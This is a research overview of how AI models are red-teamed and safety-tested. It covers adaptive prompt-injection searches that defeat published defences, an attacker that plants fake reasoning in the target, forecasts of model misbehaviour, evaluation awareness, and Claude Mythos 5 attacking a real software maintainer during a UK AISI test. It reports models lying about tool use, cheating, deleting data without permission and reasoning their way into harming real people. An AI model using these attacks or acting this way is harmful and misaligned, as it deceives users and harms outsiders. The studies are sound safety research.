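OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which makes GPT-Red a poorer surrogate for other attackers of that model. None of the human attacks from Gray Swan's competition worked when the researchers replayed them against GPT-5.6. New attacks by GPT-Red in the same type of scenario worked less than 4% of the time. But for attacks and scenarios that OpenAI had held out of training, the success rate was between 11% and almost 50%, depending on the set.

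These rates describe the model, and the tests with new attacks left out the protections that surround it in a product. Wallace and colleagues say that leaving them out inflates the success rate compared with real attacks. The rates are therefore not lower bounds for the deployed target. The zero is probably the least informative rate, because the people who wrote those attacks had never seen GPT-5.6 and could not adapt their attacks to it.

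### Fixed attacks and attacks that adapt

Any fixed set of attacks is a poor surrogate for an attacker who adapts to the target. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using attacks that adapt to the defence. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations.

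One of their methods is an automated search. A language model proposes changes to earlier attempts, a second model rates the results from 1 to 10, and the most promising attempts go back to the first model for further changes. The table compares this search, which can use up to 800 queries per scenario, to a fixed attack template from AgentDojo, a public set of tests for AI agents.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
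|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Marking the trusted text (Spotlighting) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Repeating the user's request (Prompt Sandwiching) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Separate detector (PIGuard) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Separate detector (Model Armor) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| Second run without the user's request (MELON) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence. With 80 scenarios, the 3/n rule would put the upper bound on its success rate at about 4%. That bound is correct for the template, but the search succeeded in 47% to 75% of cases. The template results also couldn't be used to rank the defences. On Gemini, PIGuard and MELON both stopped the template every time, but the search beat one 71% of the time and the other 89%.

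The search results are only lower bounds. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would also produce a high success rate against GPT-5 Mini. Against the MELON defence on the open model Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time with no information about the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge of how it works. A red team that withholds information about the defences from its automated attacker will underestimate what a well-informed attacker can do.

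A sound judge matters more when attackers are adaptive, because they optimise for whatever the judge rewards. Researchers trained one attacker against a defence called StruQ, with the goal of making the target print a chosen phrase. The attacker learned to repeat the phrase many times, since language models tend to echo repeated text. This scored highly without showing anything meaningful about the defence, so the researchers checked all their attacks by hand.

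### What the instructions change

An automated attacker also depends on its instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* started from five sets of instructions that organisations had written for human red-teamers. A language model rewrote each set for three types of harm at three levels of detail. The same automated attacker then followed all 45 versions against five open models, making 22,500 attacks in total.

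| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Worked examples | 21.7% with, 14.4% without |
| Definition of harm | 15.1% with, 18.7% without |
| Length | 18.0% short, 14.9% medium, 19.2% long |
| Detail about the harm | 18.3% low, 16.1% medium, 17.3% high |

The type of harm affected the odds of success almost as much as the choice of target did. Changing the type of harm typically multiplied or divided the odds by about 1.24, and changing the target by about 1.31. Increases of that size would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% for a change in harm type and 21% for a change in target.

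Giving the automated attacker more detailed instructions sometimes made the target look safer than it was. Against the open model GLM-5.2, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions were to look for physical harm in general, but about 5% of the time when they named a narrower danger, such as making a particular poison. This is probably because the model is better defended against obvious dangers.

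The figures for examples, definitions and length are less reliable than those for type and detail because the researchers did not vary the first three separately. Examples and definitions came with the five original texts, so other differences between those texts may explain the results.

All the attackers were language models, so the study can't show how people would respond to the same changes. The researchers also reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, in which people were frequently told what not to do, while AI agents were often told that no ethical constraints applied. If a program finds more failures than people do, this difference in instructions may be part of the reason.

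### What people and programs each miss

Automated attackers can cover thousands of scenarios and repeat the same test on every new version of a product, which people can't do. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, 12.8% of submissions succeeded against one version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with no defence, and 32.5% succeeded when a detector protected it. It is more likely that the two tests drew different people, or that the same people tried harder on one of them, than that the detector made the agent that much easier to attack.

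People still find new attack strategies. Panfilov and colleagues point out that people discovered several that automated methods do not naturally produce, such as putting a harmful request in the past tense, and that these work on many models. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among the attacks their search produced. An automated attacker that keeps recombining known tricks can run for weeks without testing the weakness a person would try first.

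The difference between automated and human attackers may be narrowing. GPT-Red learned to plant text that looks like the target's own reasoning, so the target carries out the attacker's plan as if it were its own. The researchers didn't know of this attack when GPT-Red found it, although another group discovered it independently at about the same time. GPT-5.1 resisted such attacks only 5.2% of the time. Automated attackers also find odd strings of text that no person would think to write, so relying only on people would miss some attacks too.

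### Testing people and programs on the same scenarios

The best way to learn how well a program stands in for human attackers is to give both the same scenarios. Nasr and colleagues were able to do this for 29 scenarios. Their automated search succeeded in 20 (69%), and at least one person succeeded in each of the 29. As a surrogate for human attackers, the search therefore has a miss rate of 31% (9 of 29) and a false-pass rate of 100%, because people broke all nine scenarios where it failed.

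That comparison favours people, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, only slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. So whether people or programs do better depends on how many people there are and how long they have.

A red team that wants to calibrate its program should fix these numbers in advance. It might assign three people to each scenario for two hours, with the same instructions, access and judge as the program. It should choose the scenarios at random and keep each side from seeing the other's attacks. Suppose 100 scenarios give these results:

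| | People succeed | People fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program succeeds | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Program fails | 16 | 50 | 66 |
| Total | 46 | 54 | 100 |

People succeed in 88% of the scenarios where the program succeeds and in 24% of those where it fails. If the program succeeds in 30% of the full set of 1,000 scenarios, the team can estimate that people would succeed in 0.3 × 88% + 0.7 × 24%, or about 43%. This is the same correction as for a surrogate target. The correction reduces the variance of the estimate by about a third, so having people test 100 scenarios gives about the same precision as having them test 150 without the program.

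The program broke four scenarios that the people did not, so an attacker using both methods would succeed in at least 50 of the 100. For a product that may face well-equipped attackers, 50% is a better lower bound than the program's 34% or the people's 46%.

This calibration applies only to the program, the target and the group of people tested. A relationship measured between GPT-Red and human attackers on GPT-5.1 probably wouldn't hold for GPT-5.6. Training GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks lowered GPT-Red's success rate against it, but the success rate of people who try new ideas may have fallen much less.

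## OpenAI's simulated deployments: predictions checked after release

Red teams study how a model fails under attack. Developers also need to know how often a new model will misbehave with ordinary users, which they can't observe before release. In June 2026 OpenAI described a way to forecast those rates from conversations with an older model. After release, it measured the actual rates and published the comparison, including the forecasts that failed.

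### The method in five steps

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call their method deployment simulation. It works as follows:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply, in an environment as close to the real product as possible.
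3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Fix the list of misbehaviours and the grading instructions for each, then measure how often each one occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the results.

The candidate model itself writes the replies. The only surrogates are old conversations, used in place of future ones, and a test environment, used in place of the product. The method simulates one reply per conversation because simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates in preliminary experiments.

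Finalizing the graders in advance stops the researchers from adjusting them once they know the outcome, but it also gives the forecast and the measured rate the same grading errors. Suppose a behaviour really occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, and the grader also flags 20 harmless ones. The forecast and the measured rate will then agree at about 30, which is three times the true rate.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, drawn from the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before answering. These four releases allow three forecasts, because GPT-5 has no predecessor in the data. The graders, also GPT-5 models, looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of forbidden or unsafe content, such as harassment, and the other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results.

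The researchers used conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, conversations with an attached file, and all use of business accounts, the API and the coding agent Codex.

### Predicting whether a behaviour becomes more common

The simplest forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing test, a set of "challenging prompts" from real conversations that had made earlier models misbehave. That test covers nine kinds of forbidden content, so three releases give 27 comparisons.

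| Change in the real rate | Simulation correct | Challenging prompts correct |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times, up or down | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Less than 1.5 times | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| All | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |

For large changes the simulation did much better. For small ones neither method was much better than a coin.

Three of the six large changes that the challenging prompts missed concerned extremist content. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change each time. Without extremism, the simulation predicted 9 of 10 large changes and the prompts predicted 7. Extremism therefore accounts for much of the gap between the two methods, but missing those changes is still a weakness of the prompts, because a test that every model passes can't detect a change.

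The headline figure of 12 in 13 also covers only rates that did change by at least 1.5 times, so it isn't the chance that a given forecast is right. Before release, a developer knows only which rates the simulation predicts will change that much. The paper's table of rates contains 12 such predictions, and ten had the right direction. One of those ten predicted that unsafe replies about self-harm would fall by more than 80%, but they fell by about 10%.

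### Predicting the rate itself

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports 60 forecasts, covering 20 behaviours for each of three releases. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, and the logarithms of the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91.

Both figures should be compared with a baseline. Some misbehaviours are a hundred times as common as others, and these differences tend to persist from one model to the next, so a forecaster who assumes that nothing will change will also get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the assumption of no change. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both.

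The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, per 100,000 replies. "Calculator hacking" means that the model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate (the no-change forecast) | Simulation's forecast | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
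| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would become three times as common. It also predicted that calculator hacking would almost disappear, but the rate tripled, so the forecast was 21 times too low.

Of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, the nine with the largest errors were all too low, so someone who relied on them would have expected a safer model than the one OpenAI released.

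### The preregistered test

Williams and colleagues had registered in advance how they would compare the simulation with its rivals. If p is the forecast rate of a behaviour and q is the real rate, the forecast's penalty is

−[q × ln p + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)]

The penalty is lowest when p equals q. For rare behaviours, a wrong forecast adds an extra penalty of about q × ln(q/p) − q + p. If two forecasts are wrong by the same factor, the extra penalty is therefore proportional to how common the behaviour is. The forecast for fabricated facts was only 2.5 times too low, but it received a larger extra penalty than the one for calculator hacking.

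The test checks whether the simulation's average penalty over all behaviours is lower than a rival's. The p-value is the chance of an advantage at least as large as the observed one if the simulation were no better. Williams and colleagues report the p-value at three stages.

| Forecasts | Against no change | Against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered in March, before release | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
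| Revised in April, before anyone saw the outcomes | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| After correcting two errors | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

The April revision followed improvements to the simulation. The researchers registered it the day before they first looked at the outcomes, so they couldn't have fitted it to them. But GPT-5.4 had been in public use for weeks by then. The first row shows the forecasts that could have informed the decision to release it, and they didn't convincingly beat either rival.

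The two errors were found after the researchers had seen the outcomes. Someone had copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look much worse than it was. The other error weakened the challenging-prompts forecasts. Correcting both made the simulation look less accurate relative to these forecasts, and the researchers say the final 0.047 doesn't count as confirmation.

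A few common behaviours dominate the test, so its p-value of 0.66 doesn't show that simulation is useless. Excluding fabricated facts would have made the simulation's average penalty lower than the no-change forecast's, but excluding lying about tools would have made the simulation look far worse. With 20 behaviours and one release, the test could have detected only a large and consistent advantage.

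The researchers point out that the simulation did better on the larger changes, which matter most. Its forecast was closer than the no-change forecast for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times, but for only three of the other nine. This is encouraging, but it partly results from how the behaviours were grouped, because a no-change forecast must be wrong by at least 1.5 times in the first group and by less than that in the second.

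### Finding new kinds of failure

Rates are useful only for failures someone has thought to count. When calculator hacking first appeared, in GPT-5.1, OpenAI had no grader for it. Williams and colleagues later ran their automated search on a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1 and found the behaviour, so the search would have found it before release.

The search of GPT-5.4's real conversations found nothing new. The team had calculated that a new behaviour present in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies would almost certainly occur at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. If the search catches everything that occurs ten times, then GPT-5.4 almost certainly has no new behaviour that common. The only evidence that the search is this sensitive is that it found calculator hacking, the most common misbehaviour of its kind in GPT-5.1. That was an easy case, so it is weak evidence that the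 search would catch a subtler failure.

### Two sources of error

A forecast can go wrong because the test environment differs from the product or because people's conversations change. Williams and colleagues separated the two by running GPT-5.4 in the simulation twice, once on GPT-5.2's conversations and once on its own. The second run was possible only after release. The overall error then splits into two factors:

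(simulated rate, old conversations) ÷ (real rate) = [(simulated, old conversations) ÷ (simulated, new conversations)] × [(simulated, new conversations) ÷ (real rate)]

In the first bracket, the model and the environment are the same and only the conversations differ. In the second, the model and the source of the conversations are the same, so any difference comes from the environment or from chance. The two factors can cancel. If old conversations double the rate and the environment halves it, the forecast will be exactly right despite both errors.

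The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The environment must therefore account for a factor of at least eight in the error for calculator hacking.

The researchers suspect the main cause was that the software they used to generate the simulated replies differed from the software that serves ChatGPT. They have since fixed this. Differences in how tools respond are another likely cause. Calculator hacking depends on a browser, and a model may use a browser differently if the simulated one doesn't respond as the product's does.

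The conversations had less scope to cause large errors because GPT-5.4 followed GPT-5.2 by about three months, and people presumably used the two for much the same things. Williams and colleagues warn that this may not hold when a model's capabilities suddenly change. For example, if a developer gives its chatbot access to users' bank accounts, conversations from the month before won't include the new requests users make.

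Conversations also change while a model is in use. The rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more during one model's period of use than it changed between that model and the next. Some of this variation came from changes OpenAI made, such as new system prompts. The researchers sampled conversations from each model's whole period of use, but now think the most recent ones would have been better. Because rates vary over time, the "real rate" they checked each forecast against depends on the period over which it was averaged, which ranged from two weeks for GPT-5.4 to about seven for GPT-5.2.

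### Correcting for the environment before release

The environment's error is a discrepancy of the kind that engineers estimate from a few expensive runs, and a developer can measure it before release by simulating the *old* model on its own conversations. A natural correction is

forecast = (old model's real rate) × (new model's simulated rate) ÷ (old model's simulated rate)

For harassment, GPT-5.2's simulated rate was 37.6 per 100,000, but its real rate was 56.0. GPT-5.4's simulated rate was 36.5, so the corrected forecast is 56.0 × 36.5 ÷ 37.6, or about 54. GPT-5.4's real rate was 63.4, so the correction removes most of the error. The correction doesn't always help, and over the nine kinds of forbidden content it would have reduced the typical error only from a factor of about 1.47 to 1.39. It assumes that the environment distorts both models' behaviour equally, which may not hold if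 the new model uses tools that the old one ignored.

OpenAI now reports changes in a similar way. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, with a simulation of GPT-5.5, so that errors common to both largely cancel. It predicts about the same amount of forbidden content overall, with sexual content rising from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. That increase was significant at the 10% level, but the test was not corrected for the number of behaviours tested. If 20 rates had stayed the same, up to about two would still be expected to pass by chance.

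The environment also seems to have improved. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Chance could explain most of the errors for forbidden content, but not all of the errors for misaligned behaviour.

The fifth step has been harder to keep up. OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5 in that model's system card, but by the GPT-5.6 card it had changed the simulation too much to check them fairly. It says it will prioritize such checks in future. Until then, the published evidence for the method's accuracy comes from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and the forecasts for the first two were retrospective. A developer could avoid this problem by keeping the old simulation and its graders working until it has checked every forecast made with them.

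### Simulating the tools

Chatbots mostly produce text, but a coding agent may use tools hundreds of times in one task. It reads files, runs programs and contacts other computers, and each result affects what it does next. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, and rebuilding the exact state of those systems is often impractical.

OpenAI's solution was to have a second language model invent the tools' responses. The researchers tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex. To make the responses realistic, they gave the second model four aids:

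- the tool results from the original task, which it could reuse when the new model made the same request
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a searchable collection of earlier tool requests and responses
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, the researchers showed another model two endings to the same task, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would pick the simulated ending half the time. It picked the simulated ending in 11.6% of cases when the simulator had no aids and in 49.5% when the simulator had all four. Each aid also helped when used alone.

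The judge in this test was a version of GPT-5.4, and the team had spent eight rounds tuning both the simulator and the judge. A result near 50% means that this judge couldn't tell simulated from real, but it doesn't show that a model behaves the same way with simulated tools as with real ones. Better evidence comes from rerunning GPT-5.4 on its own tasks, which gave rates of misaligned behaviour close to the real ones. OpenAI describes the match as "just about" within the margins of error.

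The aids probably help least when the new model works very differently from the old one, which is when a developer most needs them. Recorded tool results are useful as long as the two models take roughly the same steps. A very different model will make tool calls that nobody recorded, and the simulator will have to guess the results.

In later tests, simulated endings passed as real slightly less often, 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. The judge was now GPT-5.6 Sol, so the lower figures may reflect a better judge rather than a worse simulator.

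The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI roughly checked this forecast by monitoring employees' real use and saw an increase "of similar magnitude", though the card gives no figures. For the next model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) predicts an improvement. In 54,218 simulated tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol's 73. With so few flags, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Astra's reasoning also mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.6% of these tasks, so it might act differently in real ones.

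### Public conversations as a second surrogate

Only OpenAI can run this method on ChatGPT's recent conversations. Outside researchers need a substitute, and the obvious candidate is WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish their chats. Using WildChat to predict a new model's behaviour adds another layer of surrogacy. OpenAI's method already uses recent private conversations as a surrogate for future ones, and WildChat replaces those recent conversations with older public ones.

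OpenAI could check this extra layer because it had both WildChat and recent ChatGPT conversations. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each answer 100,000 WildChat conversations. Forecasts from these answers were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, which is better than chance but hardly enough for a regulator to base a decision on.

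Outsiders face another obstacle because several graders read the model's private reasoning, which companies don't usually publish. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1. The difference could be due to chance, and it probably depends on the behaviour. For example, it may be impossible to tell from the reply alone whether a model made an honest mistake or knowingly invented a fact.

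*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion post by two of the researchers, reports a correlation of 0.65 between forecasts from WildChat data and the real rates, with about 95% of the forecasts within a factor of 11. Its figures differ from the paper's because it covers two more models, o3 and GPT-5, and a slightly different list of 19 behaviours. Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 showed up with WildChat at a rate similar to the real one, even though the conversations took place before anyone could have seen that behaviour.

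Sheahan and Carroll had marked six behaviours as most relevant to agents, including lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task. The errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the other behaviours. WildChat contains little that would provoke these six behaviours. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two messages from the user, and 3% consist of a single greeting.

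A surrogate can therefore be off by only two or three times on average and still be nearly worthless for a group of behaviours. The real rates in this comparison came from ChatGPT, where agent work is much rarer than in Codex, so WildChat might do even worse for an actual coding agent. An outside auditor could reasonably use WildChat to compare how often chatbots produce hateful text, but would need a different collection to draw any conclusions about agents.

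### What ordinary conversations reveal about attackers

A random sample of conversations contains few skilled attackers, so a forecast can be accurate and still miss a serious new weakness. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 comes from such an attacker, and a new model raises the attacker's success rate from 5% to 50%. The overall rate of harmful replies then rises by only 0.45 per 100,000. A simulation of 200,000 conversations would contain about one extra harmful reply, which nobody would notice among the hundred or so that involve harassment.

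Larger samples would not fully solve this problem, because the attackers in them were responding to the old model's refusals. The simulation replays their messages unchanged, so it reveals little about how attackers would adapt to the new model. Some attackers may also be missing from the data, since anyone planning a crime has good reason to use a temporary chat or refuse to share data.

Simulated deployments can also miss rare catastrophes. OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. If people start 100 million conversations a day, it will happen about ten times daily.

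Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the uneven sampling, as engineers do for rare failures. This could help with dangers that old conversations can provoke, but it won't reveal a danger that arises only from a new tool. OpenAI therefore describes simulation as an addition to red teaming, not a replacement for it.

### What attacks reveal about ordinary conversations

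Tests with difficult prompts are no better at predicting everyday rates. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on its challenging prompts are not representative of average use. The table shows how unrepresentative they are by comparing GPT-5.4's unsafe replies to those prompts with those later measured in real use.

| Content | Challenging prompts | Real use | Ratio |
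|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 0.014% | 1,230 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 0.063% | 330 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 0.039% | 150 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 0.110% | 60 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 0.011% | 0 |

The ratio varies so much between rows that a developer can't simply divide by it, and even the order of the categories in the prompt results is wrong. Judging by the prompts, graphic violence was a bigger problem than sexual content, but in real use sexual content was eight times as common. GPT-5.4 passed every prompt about non-violent wrongdoing, yet in real use it helped with such wrongdoing about once in every 9,000 replies.

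Williams and colleagues tried to convert the prompt results into real rates. For each kind of content, they fitted a line to the results from three earlier models and used it to predict GPT-5.4's rate. The predictions were reasonable for harassment and self-harm, but 16 times too low for non-violent wrongdoing and about 46 times too low for extremism. Three models are too few to calibrate a surrogate, especially when some of the results are zero.

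Jailbreak tests have a further bias when they compare models. OpenAI built one set of jailbreaks for the GPT-6 Astra card with automated attackers whose task was to defeat its earlier models. Those models naturally did worse on it than Astra did. Some of the difference must come from choosing attacks that were already known to work on them, so the set exaggerates how much safer the new model is. (Half the attacks came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, which addresses a different problem, that of testing a model on what it has practised.)

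Some evidence suggests that everyday and adversarial tests at least rank models similarly. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and used GPT-5.4 to flag misaligned behaviour. Eleven of those models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that puts models in artificial situations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two tests ranked the same model higher in 53 of 55 pairs.

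The match is surprisingly close for such different tests, and Sheahan and Carroll are unsure how to interpret it. Models that behave well in ordinary chats may also resist pressure. Or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as making things up, and be a weaker measure of dangerous behaviour than its scenarios suggest. Newer models tend to do better on both tests, so some of the agreement may reflect when each model came out. Comparing models released within a few months of one another would show how much of the agreement remains.

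## AI agents in safety tests and in real use

OpenAI's simulated deployments start from real conversations, so they resemble ordinary use, whereas most safety tests of AI agents start from an invented situation. The model in these tests may be the same one that customers use, but the task, files and people are stand-ins. This makes the test setting the surrogate, and an agent may behave differently in it partly because it can detect that it is being tested.

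### How recognising a test changes the result

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It may show in the model's written reasoning or only in its internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes it from evaluation invariance, the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. If an aware model is also invariant, its awareness doesn't distort the test result.

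If an agent behaves differently when it suspects a test, the results can overstate or understate the danger. An agent that concludes the people around it are fake may do things it would not do to real people, which makes it look more dangerous than it is. It may also behave better than usual if it concludes that testers are judging its conduct, and the test will then miss some of the danger. Recognising a test can also inflate an ability score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model recognised a web-research benchmark and decrypted its answers.

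An agent can also recognise a test but misjudge which behaviour it rewards. In March 2026, OpenAI gave the example of a model that correctly identifies a test of whether it will refuse dangerous instructions, but wrongly concludes that it should follow every instruction. During one stage of training OpenAI's o3 model, the share of samples in which it explicitly mentioned being in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. In many of the tests, misbehaviour stayed about as common or increased.

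### OpenAI's comparison of tests with real use

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, directly measured the gap between six models' performance on tests and their performance on production decisions that "test a comparable distinction". They studied long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and must decide how to respond.

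Tests and real use are therefore matched by individual decisions rather than whole tasks. For example, a test might check whether an agent obeys a notice that forbids changes to a database. Its counterpart could be any moment in real work when an agent respected or worked around a similar restriction.

All six models succeeded less often in tests than in comparable real use. The usual worry is the opposite, that models behave well only when someone is checking. The gaps were largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose in their reasoning.

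Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the agents. Telling them only that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them the correct objective or an incorrect one shifted success rates substantially, in opposite directions. The incorrect objective presumably lowered them, since an agent that thinks it is being tested for persistence has a reason to push past an obstacle.

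A small experiment on newer models fits this result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts agents to cheat and added one line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line tells the model what is being measured as well as that it is being tested. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Adding the line therefore raised the ratio of the older model's cheating rate to the newer one's from 1.7 to 7.6. A cue that affects two models differently can distort a comparison between them. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task for this comparison, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

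### How comparable are the matched decisions?

Decisions in tests and in real use can depend on the same distinction but differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent follows 95% of clear warnings and 60% of ambiguous ones in both settings. If 90% of the warnings in real use are clear, it will follow 91.5% of them overall. If test designers prefer hard cases and make only 30% of their warnings clear, it will follow 70.5% in the test. The 21-point gap comes entirely from the different mix of warnings.

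Grading may also differ between tests and real use. A test's designers decide in advance which response is right, but a record of real work may not show whether the user had already given the agent permission to ignore a warning.

The intervention avoids these problems because it compares tests with other tests. It shows that an agent's idea of the objective can change the result, but not how much of the measured gap comes from mistaken objectives and how much from harder cases.

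Tests can be harder than real work on average and still leave out the situation that causes trouble, so their results are not a safe upper limit on misconduct. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that it had paused internal use of a new model after incidents during that use. It turned the failures into new tests and found that improving the results on them also led to safer behaviour in production. This is good evidence for tests built from real incidents, at least for failures that resemble those incidents.

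In December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discussed evaluation awareness together with external validity (whether a result holds outside the test). According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), the company acknowledges that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested. It therefore combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and internal use, simulated deployments and adversarial audits. Hsu and Arnesen write that OpenAI is also starting to track the gap between how models behave in tests and outside them. Transluce may provide an outside check. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's alignment tests capture its models' behaviour.

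### The UK test of Claude Mythos 5

The July 2026 hacking exercise in which agents acted against real people shows how much depends on the details of a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, while the other models together did so in one of 79.

Nine in 43 is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 36%. That interval reflects only the variation between repeated runs of this one challenge. The rate on other challenges might be much higher or lower.

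AISI had deliberately turned on internet access, which was its standard practice then but no longer is. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), AISI had not told the agents to avoid the internet. The breach was therefore acting against outsiders, not going online. Mythos 5 was the agent that tried to get malicious code into a public software project.

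In its reasoning, Mythos 5 called the people it targeted "personas", as though they were part of the exercise. If the information it had supported that interpretation, the incident would be weaker evidence of how it treats people when it has clear evidence that they are real.

### Replaying the attack with better information

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated, and added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then let the agent continue for up to 50 turns, while a simulator generated the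 tools' responses so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, they asked the model direct questions about the maintainer.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in each of 25 runs, where continuing includes preparing for further harmful action. When the researchers also added a section to the summary with instructions not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs. They note that such instructions would normally come from the user or operator, and that an agent might give instructions from either more weight than a line in its own summary.

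Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued in situations where they answered that continuing would harm real people. Only Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers simply asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their actions.

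Mythos 5's arguments that the maintainer was simulated were often bad. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found, in any model, favoured the conclusion that would let the attack go ahead. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training for task completion encourages it, though they acknowledge that their evidence for the cause is indirect.

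Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct in simulated tests generally as important evidence, even when the model's reasoning mentions that nothing is real. Mythos 5 made the same claim while acting on the real internet.

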